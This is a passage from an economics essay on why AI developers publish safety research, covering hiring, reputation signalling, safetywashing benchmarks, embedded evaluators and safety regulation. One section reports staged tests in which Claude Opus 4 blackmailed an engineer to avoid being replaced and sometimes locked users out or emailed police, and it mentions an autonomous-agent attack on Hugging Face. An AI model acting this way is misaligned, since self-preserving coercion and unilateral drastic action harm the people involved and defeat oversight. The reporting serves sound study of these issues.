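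The evidence on the quality of the remaining papers is more mixed. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who joined the six companies produced more highly cited AI papers than before, even as their total output fell. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Only the first result would fit a company that publishes selectively to impress recruits.

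Pay has probably become the main way to draw people out of universities. It matters less when AI companies compete with each other, because they can all pay well. Sanders and Schneier mention a reported offer by Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. If two companies offer a researcher more money than she can easily spend, the one that also lets her publish has an advantage. As she gets richer, she may even want more money to give up publishing, since each extra dollar means less to her.

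High pay also increases the career value of a paper, because publishing makes researchers visible to companies whose jobs pay several times as much as ordinary ones. Researchers early in their careers may therefore care more about publishing as top salaries rise. The figures from Akcigit and colleagues end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the largest reported offers, so they cannot show how either effect has changed since.

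### How papers help rivals recruit

The same visibility is a problem for the company that pays for the paper. Its rivals can read the names at the top.

It is hard to prove that papers cause job offers, because good researchers both publish more and get more offers. Miserocchi and colleagues addressed this using data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that releases accepted and rejected papers along with the referees' scores. Luck plays a part in whether a borderline paper is accepted. They compared accepted and rejected authors with similar scores, backgrounds and job histories, drawn from about 18,000 who first submitted between 2017 and 2020.

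Having a paper accepted at the conference raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of the six large companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. Miserocchi and colleagues summarize the effect as 2 to 6 points. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, who also became 10 points more likely to join one of the conference's sponsors within three years. The sponsors include the large technology companies, which pay for a presence there partly to meet recruits. Among students, the effect on moves to the six companies appeared only for men, while women became more likely to get a tenure-track university job.

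Most of those authors were early in their careers, so the results mainly show companies finding new talent. Studying what a company risks when its own employees publish requires following people who already work in industry. *Reveal or Conceal?* (Wu, 2023) did this using the public LinkedIn profiles of more than 40,000 people with computer science doctorates. It compared researchers who had a new paper with similar colleagues at the same firm who did not.

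Outside the largest technology companies, a researcher with a new paper and no matching patent application was 3.5 percentage points (27%) more likely to change employers in the following year, and 1.8 points (51%) more likely to move to a top company. When the firm had also applied for a patent on the work, which suggests that it considered the work valuable, the researcher was at first less likely to leave than one with only a paper.

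Wu's explanation is that a US patent application normally stays confidential for 18 months, during which the employer knows that the work is especially valuable and other firms see only the paper. Once the application became public, the pattern reversed. Over three years, authors with both a paper and a patent application were 35% more likely to move to a top company than authors with a paper alone. A company can therefore let its staff publish and still keep private some of what it knows about who its best people are, at least for a while.

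A ban on publishing costs the company 18% of a median researcher's salary each year. By Wu's estimate, publishing one paper a year raises the chance that the researcher leaves by 3.5 percentage points. Roughly, then, the costs of banning and allowing publication are equal when a departure costs the company about five times the researcher's annual salary (0.18/0.035). If replacing someone costs less than that, the company does better by allowing publication.

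Five years' salary is a lot to lose on an ordinary departure, but it may not be when a researcher takes knowledge of an unreleased model to a direct competitor. The calculation also uses a price from one group of researchers and a departure rate from another, and it leaves out researchers who would leave because of a publishing ban. A quarter of researchers would accept a ban for free, so for them any cost from departures counts against letting them publish.

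Publishing affects recruitment and retention differently at large and small companies. Wu found the strongest effects at firms outside the top group, and many of the researchers who left moved to firms in that group. A large developer that publishes can expect to attract people from smaller firms and universities, while a small firm that publishes also helps larger ones identify researchers to hire. This gives the biggest AI companies another reason to be open, besides the computing power and customers that protect their profits when they disclose a method.

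Companies that disclose research can lose executives as well as scientists. Research by Sharon James and a co-author, described in an INSEAD Knowledge article, found that firms that announced early-stage research more often also lost more of their top executives. The article cites Steve Jobs's threat, when he ran Apple, to file a patent lawsuit against the phone maker Palm if it did not stop recruiting Apple's employees, as an example of how far companies will go to keep staff.

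Researchers' reasons for wanting to publish may also affect how long a company saves on pay. Sauermann and Roach suggested in an early abstract, *The Price of Silence*, that scientists who accept lower pay because they care about advancing science may save their employer money in the long term. Those who publish to improve their career prospects may accept less now, then use their publications to ask for more later or get a job elsewhere.

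### Safety researchers

None of these studies separates safety researchers from everyone else, so the case for them rests on inference and a few well-known departures.

Safety researchers may put a higher price on publishing than other AI researchers do. Sauermann and Roach found that the price was higher for candidates who cared more about recognition from peers and contributing to society, and lower for those who cared more about money. Someone who takes a job to make AI safer will usually want other companies to use the results too, so secrecy takes away much of the point of the work. An engineer who improves a product, by contrast, can see customers benefit whether or not the work is published. But some safety researchers worry that their results could help attackers or speed up the building of more capable models, and they may prefer to keep those results private.

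The best-known moves suggest that publishing is one concern among several. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling systems smarter than people, left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. He said publicly that OpenAI had come to prioritize new products over safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed him to Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He left about six months later.

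Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, left in October 2024 to work outside industry. One of several reasons he gave was that OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects that mattered to him. He accepted that a company could reasonably have some limits on publishing.

The three people who explained their decisions in public are not a representative sample, because senior staff with a large following are the most likely to give reasons, and people who leave over pay have little reason to announce it. Still, Leike's complaint suggests that permission to publish is worth little to a safety researcher who cannot get the computing power to produce a result. A company that wants to recruit such researchers has to fund their work as well as publish it, so attracting them this way costs more than the wage studies suggest.

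Published research can also help applicants choose an employer. They can't easily tell from outside whether a company has a serious safety team or only claims to. Papers and code show what the team works on, who is in it and whether the company lets it report unwelcome results.

Fellowships go further by having outsiders do some of the research. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which took its first group in 2025, pays people to work on safety projects for several months, mentored by Anthropic researchers, and encourages them to produce a public paper. MATS, an independent programme, also pairs newcomers with mentors, some of whom work at the large AI companies. Fellows get training and a publication, and the company learns much more about a possible employee by watching them work for months than it would from an interview.

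Wu's findings on private information suggest why fellowships could be a good way to recruit. Anyone can read a fellow's paper, but only the mentor knows who had the main idea, who gave up when an experiment failed and who needed constant help. The host company can use this knowledge to make offers before its rivals learn the same things. Fellows still need public results to show other employers, because they may not get a job at the end. A company that banned publication would have to pay more for the same trial period or accept applicants with fewer alternatives.

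Publicly available code also lets a company assess people it has never met. Someone who finds a flaw in Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, or adds a useful test to it has shown an ability that Anthropic needs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can see the same contribution and try to recruit that person too.

There appear to be no public figures for 2025 or 2026 on how long safety researchers stay at each company, or on how many leave because of limits on publishing. Company-wide turnover is a poor substitute because it mixes safety staff with salespeople and product engineers. Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025, which might have offered a natural test, but the test would require knowing how many safety researchers left before and after the change, compared with colleagues whose work the new rules did not affect.

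Stern's method would give a better answer about pay. Safety researchers often have offers from more than one AI company, and a survey could record the salary, computing budget and publication policy in each offer. Comparing offers to the same person would show whether researchers accept lower pay from the more open company. The analysis would also have to separate the effect of openness from that of other differences between the employers, including shares that could be worth far more than the salary and the researcher's own view of which company is safest.

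## Building a reputation with customers, investors and the public

A job applicant can interview a company's safety researchers and ask former employees what the place is like. Customers, investors and the public have less information. They can't watch a company train or test its models, and they can't rely on its accident record, because a careless company may go years without a disaster.

A careful company needs a way to prove that it is careful. Economists call an action that does this a *signal*. It reveals a hidden quality because it would cost more for those who lack that quality. Suppose a company gains $3 million if outsiders come to believe that it is careful. It can commit to publishing the results of a tough safety test on its next model, whatever they are. A bad result would cost it $10 million in lost business. If a careful company has a 10% chance of a bad result and a careless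 one has a 60% chance, the commitment costs the careful company $1 million on average and the careless one $6 million. Only the careful company gains more than it loses on average, so outsiders can believe any company that makes the commitment.

In general, the signal works if

*C*(careful) < *R* < *C*(careless),

where *R* is the value of being believed and *C* is the expected cost of the signal to each kind of company. It fails if both costs are below *R*. A blog post about how seriously a company takes safety costs almost nothing, whoever writes it, so both kinds of company will publish one and readers learn nothing. The signal also fails if both costs are above *R*. If a bad result cost 50 instead of 10, the commitment would cost even the careful company 5 on average, and neither company would make it.

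Most safety research is stronger evidence that a company is careful than a blog post, but weaker evidence than a commitment. A good paper takes skill and computing time, which are hard to fake. But a careless company with enough money can hire excellent researchers, let them publish, and ignore their advice when it releases a product. Their papers show that the company can do safety research, but not that it uses the results. Published tests of a company's own products are better evidence, because a careless company has more to fear from them.

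Outsiders might also draw conclusions from a company's silence. *Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure* (Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim, 2024) traces how economists' views on this changed. Early theories predicted that firms would reveal everything, because investors would assume the worst about a firm that revealed nothing. Later theorists pointed out that a firm might also stay silent to avoid helping its rivals, so investors can't be sure what silence means. AI companies can give the same excuse, and can add that details of a safety test might help attackers.

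### What investors learn from papers

Baruffaldi and his co-authors also tested whether firms publish more when investors know less about them. They used mergers and closures of brokerage houses, which employ analysts to follow companies and advise investors. When a brokerage merges or closes, a company can lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to its research.

They studied 43 of these events between 2000 and 2010, which affected 760 American firms that did research and development. On average, each firm lost about one analyst. Compared with unaffected firms, they then published 10.5% to 12.6% more scientific papers, with most of the increase coming by the following year. Their research spending, patenting and hiring of scientists did not detectably change. The firms seem to have published more of the research they already had, so the finding supports reputation as a reason to publish but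 not as a reason to fund more research.

The increase came mainly from firms that needed investors and had little to lose by publishing. Firms that had trouble raising money published up to 23.5% more, while those with easy access to money showed no clear change. Firms also published about 16% more in states that did little to enforce agreements barring staff from joining competitors, compared with a statistically insignificant increase of about 4% in states that enforced them. This fits the two-decision model, since secrecy is worth less where employees can take what they know to a rival. Many leading AI developers are based in California, where such agreements are generally void.

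Published research appeals to investors partly because it is peer reviewed. In IESE Business School's *Why firms pursue scientific publications, and when they avoid them* (2023), David Wehrheim, one of the three economists, called a peer-reviewed paper "essentially an audited document". Investors seem to notice when firms publish more. Baruffaldi and colleagues found that in months when a firm published substantially more than usual (by one standard deviation), searches for news about it on Bloomberg terminals were 2.8% higher. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell its shares was also 1.6% narrower, a sign of easier trading. These differences are small, and because they are correlations, something else could have caused both the papers and the attention.

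In *Corporate Science, Innovation, and Firm Value*, Simeth and Cincera (2015) studied whether publishing firms are worth more, using data on 1,739 listed American firms in high-technology industries from 1996 to 2006. They measured value by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the book value of its assets. One more publication per million dollars of research spending was associated with a ratio about 10% higher, after accounting for research spending and patents. A firm with all its papers in the top tenth of journals had a ratio about 12% higher than a similar firm with none in those journals.

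The premium varied by industry. It was clearest for makers of scientific and medical instruments, who sell to customers trained in science. In information and communication technology, the sector closest to AI, the estimate was negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Simeth and Cincera think this suggests that publishing benefits rivals more than the firm itself where patents protect products poorly. But there may have been no effect, and the sector then consisted largely of firms making chips and telecoms equipment.

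Neither study looked at safety research, and the largest AI developers differ considerably from the firms that responded most. Alphabet and Meta have plenty of money and many analysts following them. A start-up that needs to raise billions has a stronger reason to impress investors, but it can show them its research without publishing it. Investors therefore probably account for only a small part of the return on published safety research, and most of that part probably goes to younger, lesser-known companies.

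### Do customers choose suppliers on safety?

There is even less evidence about customers. No public study seems to have measured how often businesses choose an AI supplier because of its safety research. The trade press does treat such research as useful to buyers. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, VentureBeat used them to advise businesses on what to add to their own tests. OpenAI's o3 did better on alignment in these tests than one of Anthropic's Claude models. Publishing an unfavorable result is a more convincing signal than publishing a favorable one, but nobody has shown that it brought Anthropic any customers.

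In theory, customers also have little financial incentive to pay for research on the worst risks. Suppose a supplier's research reduces the chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion by one in a million. That reduction is worth $1 million in total, or $1 to each business if the loss would fall equally on a million businesses. Each business gets this protection even if it buys from a competitor. By contrast, a model that makes fewer mistakes might save a business $50,000 a year, but only if the business buys it. A public-spirited customer might still pay extra for the research, but few managers could justify a large premium to their shareholders.

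The usual reply is that the two kinds of safety overlap. An AI agent that diverts a customer's computing power to unauthorized tasks wastes money now, and the same tendency in a much more capable model could be dangerous. A company that learns to prevent it has something to sell and also reduces the larger risk.

Safety research overlaps only partly with what customers need. The overlap includes failures that customers run into with today's products, but not failures that will appear only in more capable models, or harm to other people. An accountancy firm has no use for a filter that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon, and the filter may occasionally block one of the firm's harmless requests.

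Even customers who will pay for safety have little use for the method behind a safer product. A company could therefore publish its test results to reassure them and keep the technique that improved those results secret. If it also publishes the technique, it might at least gain a reputation for finding problems first, which is valuable to customers who expect new problems.

### Safetywashing

A company can also improve its reputation by presenting ordinary progress as safety progress, a practice known as *safetywashing*. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how easily companies could do this with the benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) of the time.

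The researchers began with the scores of 26 chatbot models on a dozen tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model one capability score. They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

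The ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation was hard to distinguish from a test of ability. Ren and his co-authors counted any correlation below 0.4 as low. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
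| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

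A careless company could easily get a good TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model, which it wanted to do anyway. A good sycophancy score was harder to get, because more capable models tended to do worse, so it was better evidence that somebody had worked on the problem.

Ren and colleagues criticized Google DeepMind for reporting one such score as a safety result. The score came from a part of the bias benchmark BBQ whose questions give enough information to answer them. BBQ's creators had included that part only for comparison, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

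A benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. A benchmark's usefulness also depends on whether researchers are comparing different models or versions of the same one. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, had a 0.96 correlation with plain accuracy across different chatbots, but it can be informative when researchers try several methods on one model. So a company has a much stronger claim to progress if it shows that a new training method improves one model's safety score without changing its general ability than if it shows that its latest model beats the last one. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything important.

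The figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models, the strongest of which included Meta's Llama 3 70B, are far out of date. Developers have also put more effort into testing how models behave in staged situations, as Petri does. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic in 2025 as saying such tests were becoming a significant focus for its alignment team. In 2024, the low correlations with capability in machine ethics came from tests of behaviour, while the test of moral knowledge had a high one. That is encouraging, but Ren and his co-authors warned against assuming that other behavioural tests would also have low correlations. They recommended reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark, which would let outsiders check.

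### When candour backfires

Staged tests also produced the best-known case of a company suffering for its openness. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a long report on how it had tested the model. In one fictional scenario, Claude worked as an assistant at a company and read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. According to the report, when Claude found serious wrongdoing by its users and had instructions to take initiative, it also sometimes locked them out of computer systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police.

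Many news stories treated this as a problem specific to Claude. Some readers even thought Anthropic was advertising the emails to the police as a feature, although its report listed them among "concerning extremes". A month later, Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Rival models had the same problem, but Anthropic had been the first to announce it, and had done so about its own product.

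Publishing an embarrassing finding should be strong evidence that a company is careful, since a careless one probably wouldn't look for such a finding and would be unlikely to publish it. But readers will only see it that way if they realize that other companies' models may behave just as badly. Otherwise, companies that report nothing will look safer than the one that reports a problem. The expected loss from publishing can then exceed the benefit even for a careful company, as in the earlier example where a bad result meant a loss of 50.

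There are no public figures on whether Anthropic lost any business because of the coverage. It may have helped in some ways, since it made Claude better known and made it sound formidable. Lawmakers and safety researchers may also admire a company for a report that alarms its customers and that its lawyers worry would look bad in court.

The finding became less tied to Anthropic over time. At a United Nations conference in July 2026, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, cited blackmail in tests as a warning about AI systems in general, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. By then, some of the reputational damage had spread to companies that had not published the result.

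### Promising access to outsiders

A company's claims are easier to believe if independent researchers can contradict them. OpenAI says it has supported independent pre-release tests of its models since GPT-4. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

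OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and details of the attack had alarmed the field. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on 12 September 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Ten days later, Constantin (2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

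OpenAI announced the programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff get six weeks at OpenAI to examine the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It also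 says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him and two other safety staff. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise".

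OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz credits the company with choosing credible partners and letting them do valuable work, but agrees that it has not kept Altman's promise.

The earlier example shows why these restrictions matter. A careless company expected to lose 6 from an honest test, more than the 3 it could gain. If it could keep two thirds of the bad findings out of the published report, its expected loss would fall to 2, which is less than the possible gain. It would then have reason to invite assessors too, and the invitation would no longer distinguish it from a careful company.

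Some of the terms limit this problem. Transluce can reveal which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive the unredacted report. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work. Readers can therefore learn that something important is missing, although they may not learn what OpenAI removed. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms because the two plan a larger assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details.

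The restriction on internal models is harder to get around. A developer may use its most capable models internally for some time before releasing them, and the public would learn nothing from Transluce about how those models behaved. The programme gives outsiders better evidence than OpenAI's own papers do, but much weaker evidence than the access Altman promised would.

### Do outside ratings reward publication?

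Most customers will never read an assessor's terms, so a published grade could be more useful to them. The best-known grades come from the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks. Axios reported that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition. They relied largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, along with a survey the institute sent to the companies.

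This method gives companies a reason to publish, since reviewers can only credit work they know about. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the survey. They may have failed because they revealed less, because they did less about safety, or both. Alibaba didn't answer either, but it didn't fail.

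However, publishing a lot was not enough to earn a high grade. The reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. A company that has never published such a commitment can't be criticized for this. Even so, the four criticized companies took the top four places, ahead of their more secretive competitors.

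Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release open-weight models. Its customers can add their own safety controls, and anyone can inspect the models. This is a fair criticism of how the index measures openness, because a company can score well by publishing documents about a model that outsiders cannot examine directly. But it doesn't excuse Mistral from answering the survey.

The survey also relies on companies to describe themselves. For an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they had commissioned outside tests before releasing a model. OpenAI said yes and listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. The form had follow-up questions, but a company describing its own arrangements can still leave out the most important restrictions, as the dispute over employee-level access later showed.

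Companies seem to care about their grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that there was little or no interest in the survey at first, while five of the nine companies completed the latest one. But completing a survey takes little effort, and there is no public evidence that the grades have changed what customers buy or what investors will pay. If large buyers required a minimum grade, companies would gain more from publishing safety research, but they would also have a stronger incentive to publish whatever counts toward the 37 indicators.

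## Shaping norms and regulation

A company that publishes a safety method early may influence later laws, which can carry fines rather than just the embarrassment of a poor grade from a campaign group. The process usually starts when a company publishes a test or policy and its rivals write similar ones. Officials then cite these as good practice, and lawmakers make the practice compulsory. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through most of these steps in two years, although lawmakers left out its most demanding promise.

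### From Anthropic's policy to California's law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, would reach level 3, and Anthropic would have to guard it more closely against theft and misuse. The company promised to test for such abilities each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. If its safeguards fell behind, it would pause training or delay the release. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea.

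Anthropic wanted other companies to copy its Responsible Scaling Policy. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such policies a prototype for regulation rather than a substitute for it. The government had already listed "responsible capability scaling" among nine practices for AI companies in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, published days before the summit.

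OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical on several kinds of danger and barred the release of any that remained above medium after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies kept Anthropic's basic design, in which dangerous abilities trigger stronger safeguards, but decided for themselves which dangers to cover and where to set the thresholds. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised, as Anthropic had eight months earlier, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

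California's first attempt to write these ideas into law, SB 1047, would have required developers to write a safety protocol and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove penalties that could apply before any harm had happened and to drop a proposed new regulator. After lawmakers accepted some of its requests, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

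A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires less. Most of its rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. It must also follow the framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. Lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying the bill would formalize what Anthropic and other leading developers already did.

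The European Union adopted more of the original idea. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners.

| | Anthropic's 2023 policy | SB 53 | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written framework | Published by choice | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories give theirs to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary |
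| Danger thresholds | Anthropic sets them | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own, and must cover four named risks |
| Stopping when safeguards fall short | Promised | Not required | Signatories proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable |
| Outside testing | No general requirement | Companies describe how they use it | Required, with exceptions |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

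Companies were loosening these policies while lawmakers were copying them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In May 2025, shortly before releasing its first model under level 3 protections, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered threats from some sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if others did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such a promise made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Axios reported that by July, outside reviewers were accusing the four highest-graded developers of "moving the goalposts" and undermining safety frameworks across the industry.

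SB 53 lets a company change its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic had also written a separate document for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. The law therefore makes it hard for a large developer to have no safety policy, but lets the developer decide how strict the policy is. The EU Code is firmer, because a signatory that judges a model's risks unacceptable must hold the model back whatever its own policy says. The company still defines the risk tiers and makes the first judgement.

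### Rules that fit, and rules that hurt rivals

A company spends less to comply with a law based on its existing practices. Suppose compliance would cost a company $1 million a year if the law used the company's own format and $5 million if it used an unfamiliar one. If publishing its policy raises the chance that the law uses its format from 20% to 50%, the company saves an average of $1.2 million a year. In the two-decision model, this saving counts toward *B*, the side benefits of publishing.

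Companies do ask for rules that match commitments they have already made. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had agreed to sign the Code and already had an agreement with the federal government's AI testing centre. A single set of rules is also easier for other developers to follow, so the proposal doesn't show that OpenAI wanted an advantage over them.

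Competitors also benefit from the saving. By the time SB 53 passed, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all had frameworks that could serve as the basis for compliance, so they gained much of what Anthropic did, even though Anthropic had done the early work. A rule gives a company a lasting advantage only if its competitors must spend more than it does to comply.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman worked out when that pays in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Their case is a large firm that competes with several smaller ones. If something raises the smaller firms' costs, they sell less at any given price, and the large firm can charge more without losing sales. It may gain even if its own costs rise too. A sufficient condition is

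Δ*P* > Δ*AC*,

where Δ*P* is how much more the large firm can charge for the amount it already sells, and Δ*AC* is the increase in its own average cost.

Say the large firm sells a million units at $10, and each costs it $6. A new rule adds 20 cents to its cost and a dollar to its rivals'. If it can now sell the same million units at $10.60, its profit rises from $4 million to $4.4 million. Unlike in a price war, the firm doesn't have to lose money first and hope to recover it later. Salop and Scheffman drew on an older case in which large American coal producers stood to gain from a high industry-wide wage, because smaller mines used more labour per ton.

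Safety rules could work in the same way if they impose large fixed costs for paperwork and testing. A $5 million compliance cost is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and 10% for one with $50 million. But a fixed cost doesn't make each extra sale more expensive, so it raises prices only if it drives small rivals out or keeps new ones from entering. SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties, and for a company just above that threshold, $5 million would be 1% of revenue. On these numbers, SB 53 would do little to help large companies shut out start-ups.

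Rules might hurt some rivals more than others because of how those rivals release their models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use, add a filter or withdraw it, but a company that releases open weights can't do any of these things to copies people have already downloaded. A law that required continuous monitoring would therefore be harder for a company like Mistral to comply with than for one like Anthropic, whatever their size. SB 53 doesn't require this, but proposals that would require it deserve more suspicion when they come from companies that keep their weights private.

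### Putting off stricter law

A company can also publish a policy to persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act. This could be worth more to the company than raising rivals' costs, since a strict law might delay a valuable model by months. If the delay would cost $500 million, reducing the chance of such a law by one percentage point is worth $5 million, and the policy might cost far less than that to write.

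Other industries offer some evidence for this motive. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued that firms cut pollution voluntarily to forestall regulation. They found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which suggests that firms did more when the threat of regulation was greater. If AI companies behave similarly, they are likely to strengthen their safety policies when strict laws look likely and relax them when the threat recedes.

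The timing of the AI policies fits this explanation only loosely. Companies made their strongest promises in 2023 and 2024, when governments in Britain, the EU and California were considering new rules, and weakened them after Donald Trump's administration turned against AI regulation. But competition between developers also became fiercer over those years, which is the reason Kaplan gave, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

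### Common rules as a way out of a race

Competition can also give companies a more respectable reason to want regulation. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves its chance of being first but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every firm.

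Suppose two companies can each cut safety. A company that does so takes 2 units of profit from the other, but it also creates an accident risk that costs each company 1.5 units.

| | Company A's result | Company B's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither cuts safety | 0 | 0 |
| Only A cuts safety | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Both cut safety | −3 | −3 |

Company A is better off by 0.5 if it cuts safety, whatever company B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore cut, and each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had. A rule that stopped both from cutting would prevent this loss without giving either an advantage over the other, so a company could lobby hard for the rule without wanting to hurt its rival.

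In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding more firms makes the race to AGI faster and more dangerous. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This helps explain how a chief executive can warn about AI and spend billions building it without necessarily being insincere about either.

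The model also gives firms a reason to publish safety policies, since a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too. However, a policy that the firm can rewrite next month is hardly convincing. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks and explain any changes. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause suggests that it thought the promise had not slowed competitors enough.

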